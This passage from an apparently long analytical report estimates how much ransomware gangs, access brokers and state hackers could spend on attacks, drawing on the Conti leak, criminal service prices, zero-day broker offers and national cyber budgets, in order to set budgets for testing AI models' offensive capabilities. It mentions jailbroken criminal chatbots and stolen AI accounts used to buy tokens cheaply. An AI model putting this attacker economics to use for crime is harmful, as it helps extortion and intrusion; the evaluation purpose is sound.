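| Reimbursements | $3.8 million | 227 |
| Total expenses | $31.2 million | 661 |

This inference could miss some ransoms and wrongly count other payments as ransoms. Only 17 of the 32 already known Conti ransom addresses had split their money, so the second condition would have missed nearly half of them. Of the likely ransom payments, $64.8 million came from the large cluster, whose owner Gray and colleagues could not identify. They suspect a trading desk or a firm that negotiates for many victims. If the owner also had other kinds of customers, some of these payments may not be ransoms, though the link to the leak and the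 exact split make that less likely.

Dividing expenses by income gives 30%, but this is not a reliable estimate of the share of its earnings Conti spent, because the two totals cover different periods. The leaked messages run for 20 months, from June 2020 to February 2022, while the $26.5 million of Ryuk ransoms went to addresses first used before March 2020. The largest likely payment, $9.5 million, dates from March 2020, before the first leaked message, but under the researchers' cut-off date it would count as Conti's. The researchers also downloaded each address's full transaction history and do not mention limiting it to the dates of the leak, so a programmer's wallet could include money from earlier or later work, or from someone else.

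The income figure also includes the affiliates' share of each ransom. Without Ryuk, Conti's traced ransoms come to $77.9 million. If the core kept 20%, it received about $15.6 million, only half of its apparent expenses. Conti may have kept a larger share, especially if salaried staff carried out some of the attacks, and it also had savings from Ryuk. But the main reason for the shortfall is probably that many ransoms are missing from the count. Gray and colleagues acknowledge this and cite an earlier Chainalysis estimate of $180 million for 2021 alone. A fifth of that is $36 million, which would have covered all of Conti's apparent expenses.

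Other estimates of spending based on the same chats are much lower. One is about $6 million over 13 months, or about $460,000 a month, and estimates of payroll range from $140,000 to $165,000 a month. Gray and colleagues' $31.2 million, spread over 20 months, is $1.56 million a month, which is more than three times the $460,000 estimate and about ten times the payroll estimates.

Much of this gap comes from what each method counts. A payroll estimate relies on managers' messages about their own staff. In one message, a manager called mango told Conti's leader that his teams cost $97,447 a month for 52 people on the main team, $23,347 for 16 reverse engineers (who take software apart to see how it works), and smaller sums for three other teams. The total was $146,294 a month for 81 people, which Gray and colleagues believe covered only one part of the organisation. A wallet total, by contrast,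 includes every payment that reached an address, whatever it was for.

The wallet total looks too high to be ordinary wages. Mango's staff cost about $1,800 a month each. At that rate, $21.9 million would pay about 600 people for all 20 months, but the chats contain only 463 user names, and some of those were probably affiliates. Some of the "salaries" were almost certainly profits, since addresses claimed by the member called tramp received $1.2 million and mango's own received $470,000. Conti's real operating costs were probably between the low and high estimates of $5.5 million and $19 million a year.

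Mango's payroll shows how cheap the labour was. At his rates, six months of wages for a ten-person OC3 team would come to about $110,000, or 11% of RAND's ceiling for the operation. The rest could pay for computing and other expenses. This comparison works better for programmers than for the people who break into networks, because intruders can earn a share of the ransom and, like Swan, may make more from one victim than a Conti programmer would in a lifetime.

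### From ransoms to a budget

The core group's budget can be written as a product:

non-wage budget = all ransoms × group's share × core's share × portion spent × portion of spending that isn't wages

The table applies this calculation to a group among the ten largest in 2025. The low and high columns give a plausible range for each factor.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
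| All ransoms in the year | $820 million | $900 million | $1.6 billion | Chainalysis's count, its expected revision, and a guess at twice the count |
| Group's share | 3% | 6% | 19% | Tenth-largest and largest variants in FinCEN's data; leading groups' share of Coveware's cases |
| Core's share of each ransom | 10% | 20% | 40% | The Gentlemen's offer; Conti's usual and highest shares |
| Portion the core spends | 15% | 50% | 100% | Readings of the Conti leak |
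| Portion of spending that isn't wages | 12% | 20% | 30% | Conti's reimbursements, without and with the mixed addresses |
| Non-wage budget | $44,000 | $1.1 million | $36 million | Product of the five factors |

The fourth factor, which is the least certain, compares Conti's yearly spending with the $36 million its core would have kept from $180 million of ransoms. The low estimate of $5.5 million a year gives 15%, and Gray and colleagues' total gives about 50%. The high figure allows for a core that spends everything it takes in, as Conti's would have done if the traced ransoms were nearly all it collected.

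In the middle case, the group collects $54 million in ransoms, and its core keeps $10.8 million. The core spends $5.4 million of that, including about $1.1 million on tools, servers and other purchases. The highest result is more than 800 times the lowest, but the five factors are unlikely to be all low or all high together, so combining their ranges properly would give a narrower spread.

The market total matters least to the budget estimate, though it gets most of the public attention. It varies by a factor of two, while the group's share and the portion spent each vary by a factor of more than six. An evaluator with a week to improve the estimate would do better to find out which group is relevant and how it is organised than to determine whether victims paid $820 million or $900 million.

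The group would not spend all of the $1.1 million on AI, but it could also redirect money from wages. If a model could do the work of mango's 16 reverse engineers, the group could spend their $280,000 in annual wages on tokens instead. The core's total spending of $5.4 million is therefore a more cautious ceiling for its development budget than its non-wage spending alone.

An affiliate's budget can be estimated per victim. Dividing $900 million in ransoms by 8,500 claimed victims gives an average of about $106,000, including victims who pay nothing. At an 80% share, the affiliate would keep about $85,000. How much of that goes on attacks is largely guesswork, because the leaked accounts mostly concern core groups. If the affiliate spends a fifth, the budget per operation is about $17,000. Varying the affiliate's share from 60% to 90% and the fraction spent from 5% to 50%, and allowing for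 uncertainty about payments and victims, gives a range of roughly $2,000 to $90,000. Chainalysis found that access brokers received at least $14 million in 2025, or just under 2% of ransoms. Affiliates buy other things besides access, but this fits a low overall budget better than a high one. The prices of individual services can narrow the range further.

An affiliate spends less than $17,000 on each attempt, because that figure is per victim and many attempts fail before there is anyone to extort. Estimates by Murray and colleagues for attacks on small firms imply that about one attempt in nine gets as far as deploying ransomware. At that rate, $17,000 per victim is less than $2,000 per attempt. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke the Gentlemen* describes a control server, used by an affiliate of the Gentlemen group, that revealed more than 1,570 victims, whereas Ransom-ISAC confirmed only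 66 in the group's leaked chats. The counts cover different things, but they suggest that many break-ins never lead to a ransom.

A group that picks its victims carefully needs a separate estimate. The Silent Ransom Group's records list about 50 organisations, so if the alleged $207 million is right, it made about $4 million for each one it pursued. Spending 1% of that would mean a budget of $40,000 per target. The purchases Martin found in the chats included a $3,200 printer for making identity cards, payments to forgers, and advertisements to recruit people who would walk into law firms posing as IT staff. The leader estimated that only one recruit in ten was usable. A gang like this could easily afford a large token budget, but it was spending its money on getting people into offices.

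## Using the prices of criminal services and exploits

A group's income limits what it can spend, but an attacker who can buy what they need may spend far less. Criminals sell access to companies' networks, ransomware, stolen passwords and exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). If working access to a network costs $500, an attacker who only wants money has no reason, however rich they are, to spend $5,000 on tokens to get the same access using a model.

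The price limits what an attacker would spend per success, so the limit per attempt is lower. If *P* is the price, *q* the chance that a purchase works, and *p* the chance that one attempt with the model produces something equally good, the attacker would spend at most *pP*/*q* on each attempt. For example, if entry costs $439 and half of all purchases are useless, a working entry costs $878 on average. The attacker would then pay up to about $44 per attempt if one attempt in 20 succeeds, and less than a dollar if one in 1,000 does. This amount also has to cover the attacker's time. At the $1,800 a month that Conti paid mango's staff, half an hour of supervision costs about $6.

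Much depends on whether the two products are equivalent. A broker sells entry to whichever networks it already has, which suits a gang that will extort anyone but is no use to someone who wants one particular company. Breaking into a chosen target costs far more. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), an anonymous compilation, lists a $55,000 contract under which i-Soon, a Chinese hacking company, broke into Vietnam's economy ministry. That is about 125 times the $439 in the example.

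If nothing equivalent is for sale, market prices no longer limit what an attacker would spend. The evaluator then has to go back to estimating the budget from what the attacker owns and what a successful attack would be worth. The same applies if nobody will sell the product to this attacker, or if the attacker wants 5,000 entries in a month and the whole market offers only a few hundred.

### Access to networks

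The average price of access to a victim fell 69%, from about $1,427 in the first quarter of 2023 to $439 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Darkweb IQ, a cybercrime prevention firm. The Chainalysis report *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* includes these figures. Chapman (2026), in *Stay Ahead of Ransomware*, gives an average asking price of about $671 for 2025.

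Darkweb IQ attributes the fall in the average price to an oversupply of cheap access that is hard to use, which it links to automation, AI-assisted tools and infostealer logs (passwords that malware has copied from infected computers). Its own monthly counts only partly fit this explanation. Private offers of access rose from 646 in January 2025 to 1,127 in June, but they dropped back to 675 by January 2026 and the average price still fell. The oversupply may have been in public listings or password logs, which those counts may not cover.

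The average could also have fallen because brokers now list more low-quality access, even if the price of good access stayed the same. Darkweb IQ says that verified access with high privileges, such as control over a company's whole Windows domain, still sells at a premium. An evaluator who used $439 as the price of such access would set the limit too low.

The payments that Chainalysis traced also suggest that some buyers pay much more than the average. Darkweb IQ's monthly counts for 2025 add up to 8,873 private offers. At $671 each, they would have cost about $6 million, less than half of the $14 million that brokers received. Expensive sales could explain much of the difference, but so could sales that Darkweb IQ didn't count. Brokers also buy from one another, so the $14 million includes some access more than once.

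Even so, the average is useful for ordinary cases. The ransom figures implied that an affiliate could spend up to about $2,000 per attempt. If the affiliate can buy a usable entry for $439, or $878 after allowing for duds, it would make little sense to spend the full $2,000 on getting in. The rest would pay for the work inside the network. Many attackers do seem to start from someone else's break-in. Chapman cites figures from Mandiant, a firm that investigates attacks, showing that attackers got in through an earlier compromise in 30% of cases, double the previous year's share.

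AI can affect the price, though. Brokers can use models too, and Darkweb IQ already counts AI-assisted tools among the reasons for the fall in prices. Today's price indicates the most an attacker would pay now, but a model that produced entries for much less, such as $50, would push the market price towards that figure.

Chainalysis also argues that payments to brokers give early warning of attacks. In its summary, the company says that spikes in these payments typically precede increases in ransoms and leak-site posts by roughly 30 days. Its analysis took the days in 2025 when brokers' income was in the top quarter and added up how far ransom payments and claimed American victims exceeded the daily average over the next 30 days. Ransom payments began to rise almost at once and leak-site posts after a lull of about ten days, so the increases began within 30 days rather than after a 30-day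 delay.

The purchases themselves also don't easily explain an almost immediate rise in ransoms, since the buyer still has to enter the network, steal or lock the files and negotiate. Perhaps both kinds of payment rise when criminals are busy. The method makes this difficult to rule out, because a quarter of the year is about 91 days, and the 30-day windows that follow those days overlap heavily. Chainalysis adds that some buyers of access have no interest in ransomware and that many ransomware attacks don't involve a broker. The finding supports the idea that attackers buy access, but it is weak evidence about how long they take to use it.

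Access can also be worth more in bulk. The Gentlemen went from no victims in August 2025 to 166 in the first quarter of 2026, when it was the third-ranked ransomware group in the world. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) attributes this growth partly to access the group had already stockpiled. A new group might pay more than the going rate for a model that could build such a stockpile quickly.

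### Ransomware, phishing kits and AI accounts

Ransomware-as-a-service usually has no fixed price, because the affiliate pays a share of each ransom. A 10% to 20% share of Chainalysis's median ransom for 2025 is about $6,000 to $12,000. LockBit's share of Swan's $2 million ransom was $400,000.

An affiliate who could get equivalent ransomware from a model would keep the core's share of the ransom, so the limit on spending is much higher here than for access, at least for an affiliate with rich victims. The limit is still below the full share, because the core also provides the leak site, the payment system and a name that victims have reason to fear. The affiliate also pays only after a victim does, so a beginner with no savings can join, even though they couldn't spend $50,000 on developing ransomware first. Some sellers charge a subscription instead and profit whether or not anyone pays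 a ransom, as Nathaniel Jones of the security company Darktrace pointed out in The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*.

The price of a subscription should be divided among the attacks it supports. Phishing kits, which supply fake login pages and the software that collects passwords, are often sold by subscription. Suppose a kit rents for $300 a month and the attacker runs 30 campaigns in that time. The kit costs $10 per campaign, or $3,600 a year. An attacker who expected to phish for a year might spend up to $3,600 once to have a model build an equally good kit, but would not spend that much on each campaign. For stolen passwords, the relevant price is that of the whole batch divided by the number of passwords that open something useful, because most of the batch may be out of date or belong to people of no interest.

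The price of a working criminal AI tool limits what an attacker would spend on getting past a model's refusals, but barely changes the budget for the attack itself. These tools are chatbots that their sellers advertise as willing to help with crime, and many are probably ordinary models with a jailbreak. If one works and rents for $100 a month, an attacker won't spend thousands on fine-tuning a model to stop it refusing.

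Stolen AI accounts let attackers buy more tokens with the same budget. Suppose a criminal pays $100 for an account and can use $2,000 worth of tokens before the owner or the provider notices. Each dollar then buys $20 worth of tokens at the provider's price. An attacker with a limit of $44 per attempt could use $880 worth of tokens, while a test that spent $44 at the normal rate would use only one-twentieth as many. The evaluator should therefore record the limit in dollars and convert it into tokens at the price the attacker pays. If accounts get shut down quickly, the discount matters less for long attempts than for short ones.

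### Zero-days

A zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, can cost thousands of times as much as ordinary access. Brokers buy exploits for these flaws from researchers and resell them, mostly to governments, and several brokers publish what they will pay. Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates, offers up to $7 million for an iPhone exploit and up to $5 million for an Android one, according to ForkLog's *The zero-day market*. SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program* lists its 2024 offers for exploits of messaging apps and browsers. SecurityWeek reported an offer of $20 million from Operation Zero, a Russian broker. The same firm later offered $4 million for Telegram exploits, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Firm Offers $4 Million for Telegram Exploits*.

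| Target | Highest advertised payment | Broker and date |
|---|---|---|
| Phones, full exploit chain | $20 million | Operation Zero, 2023 |
| iPhone | $7 million | Crowdfense, 2026 |
| Android | $5 million | Crowdfense, 2026 |
| iMessage or WhatsApp | $5 million | Crowdfense, 2024 |
| Telegram, full exploit chain | $4 million | Operation Zero, 2025 |
| Safari browser | $3.5 million | Crowdfense, 2024 |
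| Chrome browser | $3 million | Crowdfense, 2024 |
| Telegram, victim has to click once | $500,000 | Operation Zero, 2025 |

An exploit chain combines several flaws because one flaw rarely gets through all of a modern phone's layers of protection. The best chains need no action by the victim. The Telegram offers differ eightfold depending on what the exploit can do, so "a Telegram exploit" is too vague to price.

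Phone exploits dominate these lists, but a ransomware group needs to get into a company's servers. Flaws in office software and in edge devices (equipment such as firewalls that connects a company's network to the internet) are more useful for that and cost much less. TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter*, which surveys public price lists as of early 2026, finds that Crowdfense prices edge-device flaws well below other exploits. Zerodium, an older broker, once offered $400,000 for a Microsoft Outlook exploit. One forum seller asked $30,000 for an exploit for FortiOS, the software on Fortinet's firewalls.

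Even a $30,000 exploit costs 68 times the average price of access to one network, but an exploit can work on many networks. Chainalysis reports that Cl0p, an extortion group, used a zero-day in Oracle's business software against hundreds of organisations in 2025. If an exploit like that cost $500,000 and reached 300 victims, it would cost less than $1,700 per victim. The purchase therefore belongs in the group's development budget.

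The limit a price sets also depends on who can buy. Crowdfense's customers are governments and law-enforcement agencies, so a ransomware gang can't choose between paying Crowdfense $7 million and spending $7 million on tokens. The gang's limit is instead what it could earn from an iPhone exploit, which may be far less. Operation Zero looks less selective about its customers. When the US Treasury sanctioned the firm in February 2026, it also sanctioned a suspected member of the Trickbot crime gang for helping the firm's owner.

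Anyone who finds an exploit can also earn money by selling it, without attacking anyone. A researcher who could sell an exploit for $2 million might reasonably spend up to $1 million on tokens for a 50% chance of finding one. Testing whether a model can find zero-days may therefore require a much larger budget than ransom income would suggest, provided that the finder can fund the search upfront and has a broker who will pay.

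### Which prices to believe

An advertised price may be very different from what anyone has paid. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* sorts price evidence into eight tiers, which an evaluator can reduce to five:

| Evidence | What it establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Court record | What the parties agreed or paid, with lawyers on both sides able to dispute it | Peter Williams's sales to Operation Zero |
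| Leaked invoice or contract | What one party billed or agreed to pay | $45,000 for an Adobe Flash exploit, 2013 |
| Completed sale that a party disclosed | What the buyer or seller says changed hands | $50,000 for a Linux exploit, 2007 |
| Broker's offer | The most a broker says it would pay for the best version | Crowdfense's $7 million |
| Forum asking price | What a seller hopes to get | $30,000 for the FortiOS exploit |

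The Linux sale shows how much offers for the same exploit can vary, even when the sale is genuine. A US government agency offered the researcher Charlie Miller $80,000 on the condition that the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux. The agency eventually paid $50,000 without that condition. Another agency had offered $10,000.

Leaked emails from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, show that it paid $80,500 for an Adobe Reader exploit listed at $100,000 (81% of the asking price) and $95,000 for a Windows exploit listed at $150,000 (63%). Two sales from about 2014 can't establish a general discount, but they are better evidence than the compilation's unsourced rule that brokers pay 30–70% of their advertised maximums.

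The compilation also wrongly dates Williams's sentence to October 2025, when he pleaded guilty, and lists the $10,000 offer that Miller declined as a confirmed sale. Its tiers are still a sensible way to grade evidence. Under them, the average access prices are fairly weak evidence, since Chapman's figure is for access "being offered". The $14 million in traced payments is stronger evidence that money changed hands, but it doesn't show the price of any single sale.

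### What Operation Zero paid Peter Williams

The best recent evidence on zero-day prices is the case of Peter Williams, an executive at Trenchant, which sells hacking tools to the US government and its allies. Between 2022 and 2025 he stole at least eight exploit components and sold them to Operation Zero. The contracts were worth up to $4 million, and he received $1.3 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

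Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* reports the individual sums from court papers. Williams agreed to sell the first exploit for about $240,000 in 2022. A December 2023 contract set a price of $2 million for one tool. A June 2025 contract was worth $500,000, with $300,000 due up front and the rest in two payments of $100,000. He also agreed to provide at least three months of support for one tool at $10,000 a month.

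Dividing the $1.3 million by eight gives about $160,000 per component, and dividing the $4 million gives $500,000. Neither average is a good estimate of what a typical exploit costs, because the contracts varied so much. The gap between the totals doesn't prove that Operation Zero cheated Williams. The contracts generally promised a first payment once the broker had confirmed that the code worked, and more if it kept working, and the FBI confronted Williams in August 2025, before the last instalment on his final sale was due. Zero Day notes that the court papers describe the $1.3 million as upfront payments, so he may have received more.

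The $2 million contract is the most useful of these for judging brokers' offers. It matched a bounty that Operation Zero had advertised three months earlier, so at least one public offer led to a contract at about the advertised price. But the broker made much of the money conditional, so a criminal who hoped to recover the cost of tokens by selling an exploit would have to allow for a software update ending the payments.

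A thief like Williams may also charge less than an honest developer, because he has no development costs to recover. He told the FBI that two of the eight tools were worth about $35 million, apparently in sales his employer had lost. The court later ordered him to pay $10 million to Trenchant and its parent company, on top of $1.3 million he already owed, Zero Day reported. Those sums measure damage to a business that could sell the same tool to several governments, so they shouldn't be used to estimate what a buyer would pay for one copy.

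### Scams, exclusivity and second-hand tools

Some advertised prices come from buyers who may never pay them. The company IRIS C2 promised up to $7 million for exploits, the same as Crowdfense. *Fake Names, Real Felonies, and a Startup Hunting for Hackers* (2026) reports that, according to an investigation by the news site Krebs on Security, two convicted felons with a history of fraud ran IRIS C2. An evaluator who averaged public offers would have given its offer the same weight as Crowdfense's. Sellers can cheat too, which makes the listed price too low to use as a limit. If only one seller in four delivers, a $439 entry costs $1,756 on average, and the attacker has more reason to use a model instead.

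Exclusivity, by contrast, raises the price of exploits. A government may pay a large premium for exclusive use, because each additional user makes it likelier that someone will discover the flaw and fix it. Legal buyers, who want the flaw fixed, pay much less. Google's record payment for an Android exploit chain was $605,000 in 2022, according to ForkLog, compared with the $5 million that Crowdfense now offers. A criminal planning one quick campaign would not pay for years of secrecy. An exploit found with a model may not be exclusive anyway, since anyone else with the same model could find the same flaw. The evaluator should therefore treat the price of an exclusive exploit as a high estimate of what a criminal would spend to find one.

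These tools also spread between attackers, so high prices don't mean that only rich attackers have them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) traces the use of a chain of six flaws that let attackers take over iPhones running iOS 18.4 to 18.7. In November 2025, Google saw an unidentified group using it against people in Saudi Arabia through a fake Snapchat site, and later that month saw activity in Turkey linked to PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance company. By December, a suspected Russian espionage group was using it against Ukrainians.

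Some of these users seem to have understood the tool poorly. The first group's version loaded the wrong exploit for some phones, and a Russian comment in the espionage group's code suggests that its programmers didn't know whether one step was necessary. Both groups could still run attacks they might not have been able to develop themselves.

In March 2026, about a week after Google published its findings, a version of DarkSword appeared on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Apple had already fixed the flaws, but up to a quarter of iPhones were still running iOS 18, according to CyberScoop's *DarkSword’s GitHub leak threatens to turn elite iPhone hacking into a tool*. Attackers willing to target phones without the updates could now download for free what had been an expensive government tool.

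Google's account of DarkSword covers surveillance companies and suspected state groups, and doesn't show ordinary criminals using it. An earlier iPhone exploit kit did reach ordinary criminals. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces the kit's 23 exploits from a surveillance company's customer in February 2025 to the same suspected Russian group that summer. By the end of the year, a profit-seeking group in China was using the kit on fake financial websites to steal cryptocurrency. Google doesn't know how the kit changed hands but thinks there may be a market for "second hand" zero-days. One of the flaws had been fixed in January 2024, almost two years before the Chinese group's campaign.

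This group needed only an old kit and victims who hadn't updated their iPhones, but an evaluator who relied on Crowdfense's price list would have assumed it needed millions of dollars. A model may be most useful to such an attacker for adapting existing code, and Rocky Cole of the security company iVerify told CyberScoop that AI makes such changes easier. The price of a new zero-day is a poor guide to what the attacker would spend on that work. A fairer comparison is the cost of hiring a programmer to adapt exploit code the attacker already has.

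## Estimating the budgets of states and of attackers not seeking profit

The estimates for criminals assume that an attack has to pay for itself. A gang that expects $50,000 from a victim won't spend $60,000 getting in. A government that wants a rival's missile plans has no such limit. The plans aren't for sale and nobody can put a dollar value on them, so officials have to weigh the operation against other uses of the same hackers.

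The cost of a state operation is also hard to estimate, because the state paid for most of it earlier. Its hackers draw salaries whether or not they attack a given target, and they may already have a way in. Gellman and Nakashima (2013), in *U.S. spy agencies mounted 231 offensive cyber-operations in 2011, documents show*, quote an intelligence official who compared keeping such access to leaving a window unlocked for a later visit. Suppose an agency hides software in a router in 2024 and uses it two years later to shut down a network. The shutdown might cost a few weeks of staff time, which greatly understates what another attacker would have to spend to do the same. The agency's total budget overstates that amount, because it also pays for thousands of other things.

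### National budgets

The standard historical evidence is the US intelligence budget for fiscal 2013, which Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), leaked to the Washington Post. Gellman and Nakashima used it to describe GENIE, the NSA's programme for breaking into foreign networks and secretly controlling them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Black Budget* gives the total for all the intelligence agencies' cyber operations. The public figures for recent years are mostly Pentagon requests to Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request* (2025) breaks down the 2026 request, and Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026) covers one line of the next year's.

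| Budget line | Amount per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| All US intelligence cyber operations, 2013 | $4.3 billion | Offence and defence |
| GENIE, 2013 | $651.7 million | Breaking into foreign networks and keeping control of them |
| NSA purchases of software flaws, 2013 | $25.1 million | Flaws bought secretly from private sellers |
| Pentagon cyberspace operations, 2026 request | $5.4 billion | Offence and defence |
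| Cyber Mission Force, 2026 request | $1.3 billion | The operational arm of US Cyber Command, part of the line above |
| AI for Cyber Operations, 2027 request | $138 million | Cyber Command's AI tools for offence, defence and intelligence |

Dividing GENIE's $651.7 million by the 231 offensive operations in the same leak does not give a meaningful cost per operation. The money is for 2013, but the operations took place in 2011. More importantly, most of GENIE's work was spying, and US officials counted an operation as offensive only if it was meant to manipulate, disrupt or destroy data or machines. The result, $2.8 million per operation, would therefore include the cost of spying that the count of operations leaves out.

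Dividing GENIE's budget by its staff is a little safer. GENIE had 1,870 people, so it cost about $350,000 per person per year, though the staff figure probably dates from 2011 and the money also paid for equipment. At that rate, the 100 people in one of RAND's OC4 operations would cost $35 million for the year, but RAND's ceiling is $10 million. Either that ceiling leaves out most of the wages and equipment, or it is too low for an agency like the NSA. Inflation since 2013 widens the gap.

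The leak also shows that a shortage of human operators limited GENIE more than money did. In 2011 the NSA had active implants (hidden software that gives it control) on 68,975 machines but made full use of only 8,448, or 12%, because people had to operate them remotely. It was bringing in an automated system, TURBINE, to manage "potentially millions" of implants. A model that could competently run routine operations on the underused machines might have been worth far more to the NSA than one that found more ways to break into machines.

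The shortage of people seems to persist. Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, said in September 2026 that the department receives far more requests for cyber operations than its forces can fulfil, according to Otto (2026) in *Pentagon cyber chief*. The department has asked for nearly $20.5 billion for all cyberspace activities in fiscal 2027, up from $15.1 billion, MeriTalk reports. This total is a poor guide to spending on attacks because it includes defence. In the 2026 request, $9.1 billion was for cybersecurity, which mainly means protecting the Pentagon's own systems. The details of many of the other programmes may be classified, and the public requests contain nothing as specific as the GENIE line.

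The $138 million for AI is the most relevant figure for an evaluator. Cyber Command asked for only $5 million in the previous year, and it expects to need $124 million in 2028, $50 million in 2029 and $47 million in 2030. This looks like a development budget, with heavy early spending on tools that operators will reuse. The plans for offence include automated mission planning and faster selection of targets. Breaking Defense doesn't report how much is for offence, but the request lists four areas of work, and if offence got a quarter, that would be about $35 million in one year, or 3,500 times the cost of a $10,000 test. Some of that would go on training and data systems unrelated to elicitation, and the NSA may spend much more in secret.

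All these figures describe one unusually rich country. An evaluator worried about Iran, which US officials in 2013 considered a distant third behind China and Russia, can't simply use them.

### What Chinese agencies paid i-Soon

Leaked contracts can be more useful than budgets because they show the price of a particular job. The documents leaked from i-Soon include many sales smaller and larger than the $55,000 contract for Vietnam's economy ministry. Star Tribune and Defense One (2024) report several of these prices. The price of an inbox comes from a US indictment of eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese officials, all still at large, so it remains an allegation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims* summarises the charges.

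| What i-Soon sold | Price | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a private website of Vietnam's traffic police | Under $15,000 | One contract |
| Data from Vietnam's economy ministry | $55,000 | One contract |
| A hacked email inbox | $10,000–$75,000 | One successful break-in |
| Monitoring of an email address | $125,000, or $300,000 for three years | One year, or three |
| Software for hacking X accounts and spreading disinformation | $100,000 | A tool for repeated use |
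| Personal data behind social media accounts | $278,000 | One collection of data |

i-Soon charged $10,000 to $75,000 for each inbox it successfully hacked, so the fee had to cover its failed attempts as well as its wages and profit. A contractor that expected one attempt in 20 to work would spend at most $500 to $3,750 per attempt, whether on people or on tokens. Market prices therefore limit the part of state hacking that governments buy from companies that need to make money.

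The buyers were also smaller than a national government. Prosecutors say i-Soon worked for at least 43 bureaus of China's two security ministries, and a local government in the southwest bought access to the Vietnamese police site. A customer like that has a budget near the bottom of RAND's OC3, alongside criminal gangs. An evaluator who writes "China" in a test plan could mean that local government or the country's best military hackers.

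Dakota Cary, an analyst of Chinese hacking, called the price of the economy ministry's data "pretty damn cheap" in The Record. He thought it reflected the number of buyers, the supply of hackers and the weakness of the target's security. Low wages must also have helped keep the price down, and employees complained about their pay in the leaked chats. Prosecutors say that i-Soon took in tens of millions of dollars from about 2016 through 2023 and at times had more than 100 employees. If it took in between $20 million and $90 million, that was roughly $25,000 to $110,000 per employee per year, compared with the $350,000 per person that the NSA spent on GENIE.

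The same money buys several times as many hackers in Chengdu as at the NSA, but no more AI tokens, so an evaluator can't compare Chinese and American attackers by converting everything to dollars. The evaluator should record the number of people separately and convert only the part of the budget that would go to AI.

The prices may understate what the hacking cost, because i-Soon sometimes broke into a network on its own initiative and then tried to sell the data. It bore the cost of these break-ins even when nobody bought the data.

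The X software needs different treatment because a customer could use it against many accounts. The same is true of commercial spyware, which governments usually buy as a licence. The licence fee belongs in the development budget because the cost per phone depends on how many phones the buyer infects. An agency that pays $5 million a year for software that can infect 100 phones spends $50,000 per phone if it infects all 100, and $500,000 per phone if it infects ten.

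### Counting hackers

For countries that publish no budget and whose contracts have not leaked, the available evidence is often a headcount. South Korea's defence ministry estimated in January 2015 that North Korea had 6,000 people working on cyber warfare, up from an estimated 3,000 in 2013 (Arthur, 2015, *North Korea doubles cyber effort*). By October 2024, South Korea's military estimated the number at about 8,400 (The Korea Times, 2024, *N. Korea's 8,400-strong hacking group escalates attacks on S. Korea*).

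These are one government's estimates of its enemy, and the 2015 white paper gave no details. The North may have doubled its force in two years, or the South may have changed how it counts. It is also unclear how many of the 8,400 break into networks rather than write software or maintain servers.

Converting the headcount into a budget makes the estimate much more uncertain. Employing 8,400 people would cost about $180 million a year at the $1,800 a month that Conti paid mango's staff, and $2.9 billion at GENIE's rate. North Korea probably pays its hackers less than Conti did, so even the lower figure could be too high. A headcount is better evidence of how many operations a country can run at once than of how much it could spend on a model.

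### North Korea's stolen cryptocurrency

North Korea is a mixed case because its government steals for revenue. *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto* (Garcia, 2025) reports Chainalysis's estimate that the country stole about $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, 59% of the $3.4 billion stolen worldwide. About $1.4 billion of North Korea's total came from one exchange, Bybit.

On 29 October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean group that it also holds responsible for the Bybit theft. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, cites Chainalysis's figure of more than $13 billion in losses to suspected North Korean hacks from 2021 through 2026. The Binance theft accounts for nearly half of that total. An evaluator who used North Korea's 2025 income from theft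 as the estimate for 2026 would have been too low by a factor of at least three.

The hackers can spend much less on hacking than they stole. The first deduction is for money they never got to use. Greig (2026) reports in *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* that several cryptocurrency platforms froze $2.7 billion of the Binance funds, and that the US Justice Department got court approval to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of that. This leaves about $3.6 billion.

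The second deduction is for laundering. Michael Barnhart, who tracks North Korean hackers at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly hands stolen funds to Chinese launderers in return for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then bear the risk of a freeze. If they had already paid for some of the $2.7 billion, the loss is theirs and the first deduction is too large. US authorities say they began working with the industry within minutes of the theft to freeze funds, which makes it more likely that North Korea bore most of the loss.

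Finally, the government decides what to do with the proceeds. The FBI says the government spends them on its weapons programme, and nobody outside the country knows how much goes back to the hackers. If the launderers paid the government half of the $3.6 billion and it returned 1% of that to hacking, the hackers would get $18 million. At 10%, they would get $180 million. The choice between 1% and 10% is a guess, and calculating the budget as a share of the proceeds may be the wrong approach. A ransomware gang with no ransoms eventually runs out of money, but TraderTraitor would probably have had a budget for 2027 even if the Binance attack had failed.

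Expected profit gives a more useful upper limit. If North Korea could expect $1.8 billion from a theft like this one, a $10 million operation (RAND's ceiling for OC4) would be worth trying at any chance of success above one in 180. Few targets are that rich. Chainalysis put the average reported loss per attack at $185 million in 2026, and half of that would justify spending $10 million only if the attack had at least a one-in-nine chance of working. The average excludes failed attacks, and the Binance theft raises it, so a typical target would justify spending less. Even so, the group could sensibly spend millions of dollars on one victim.

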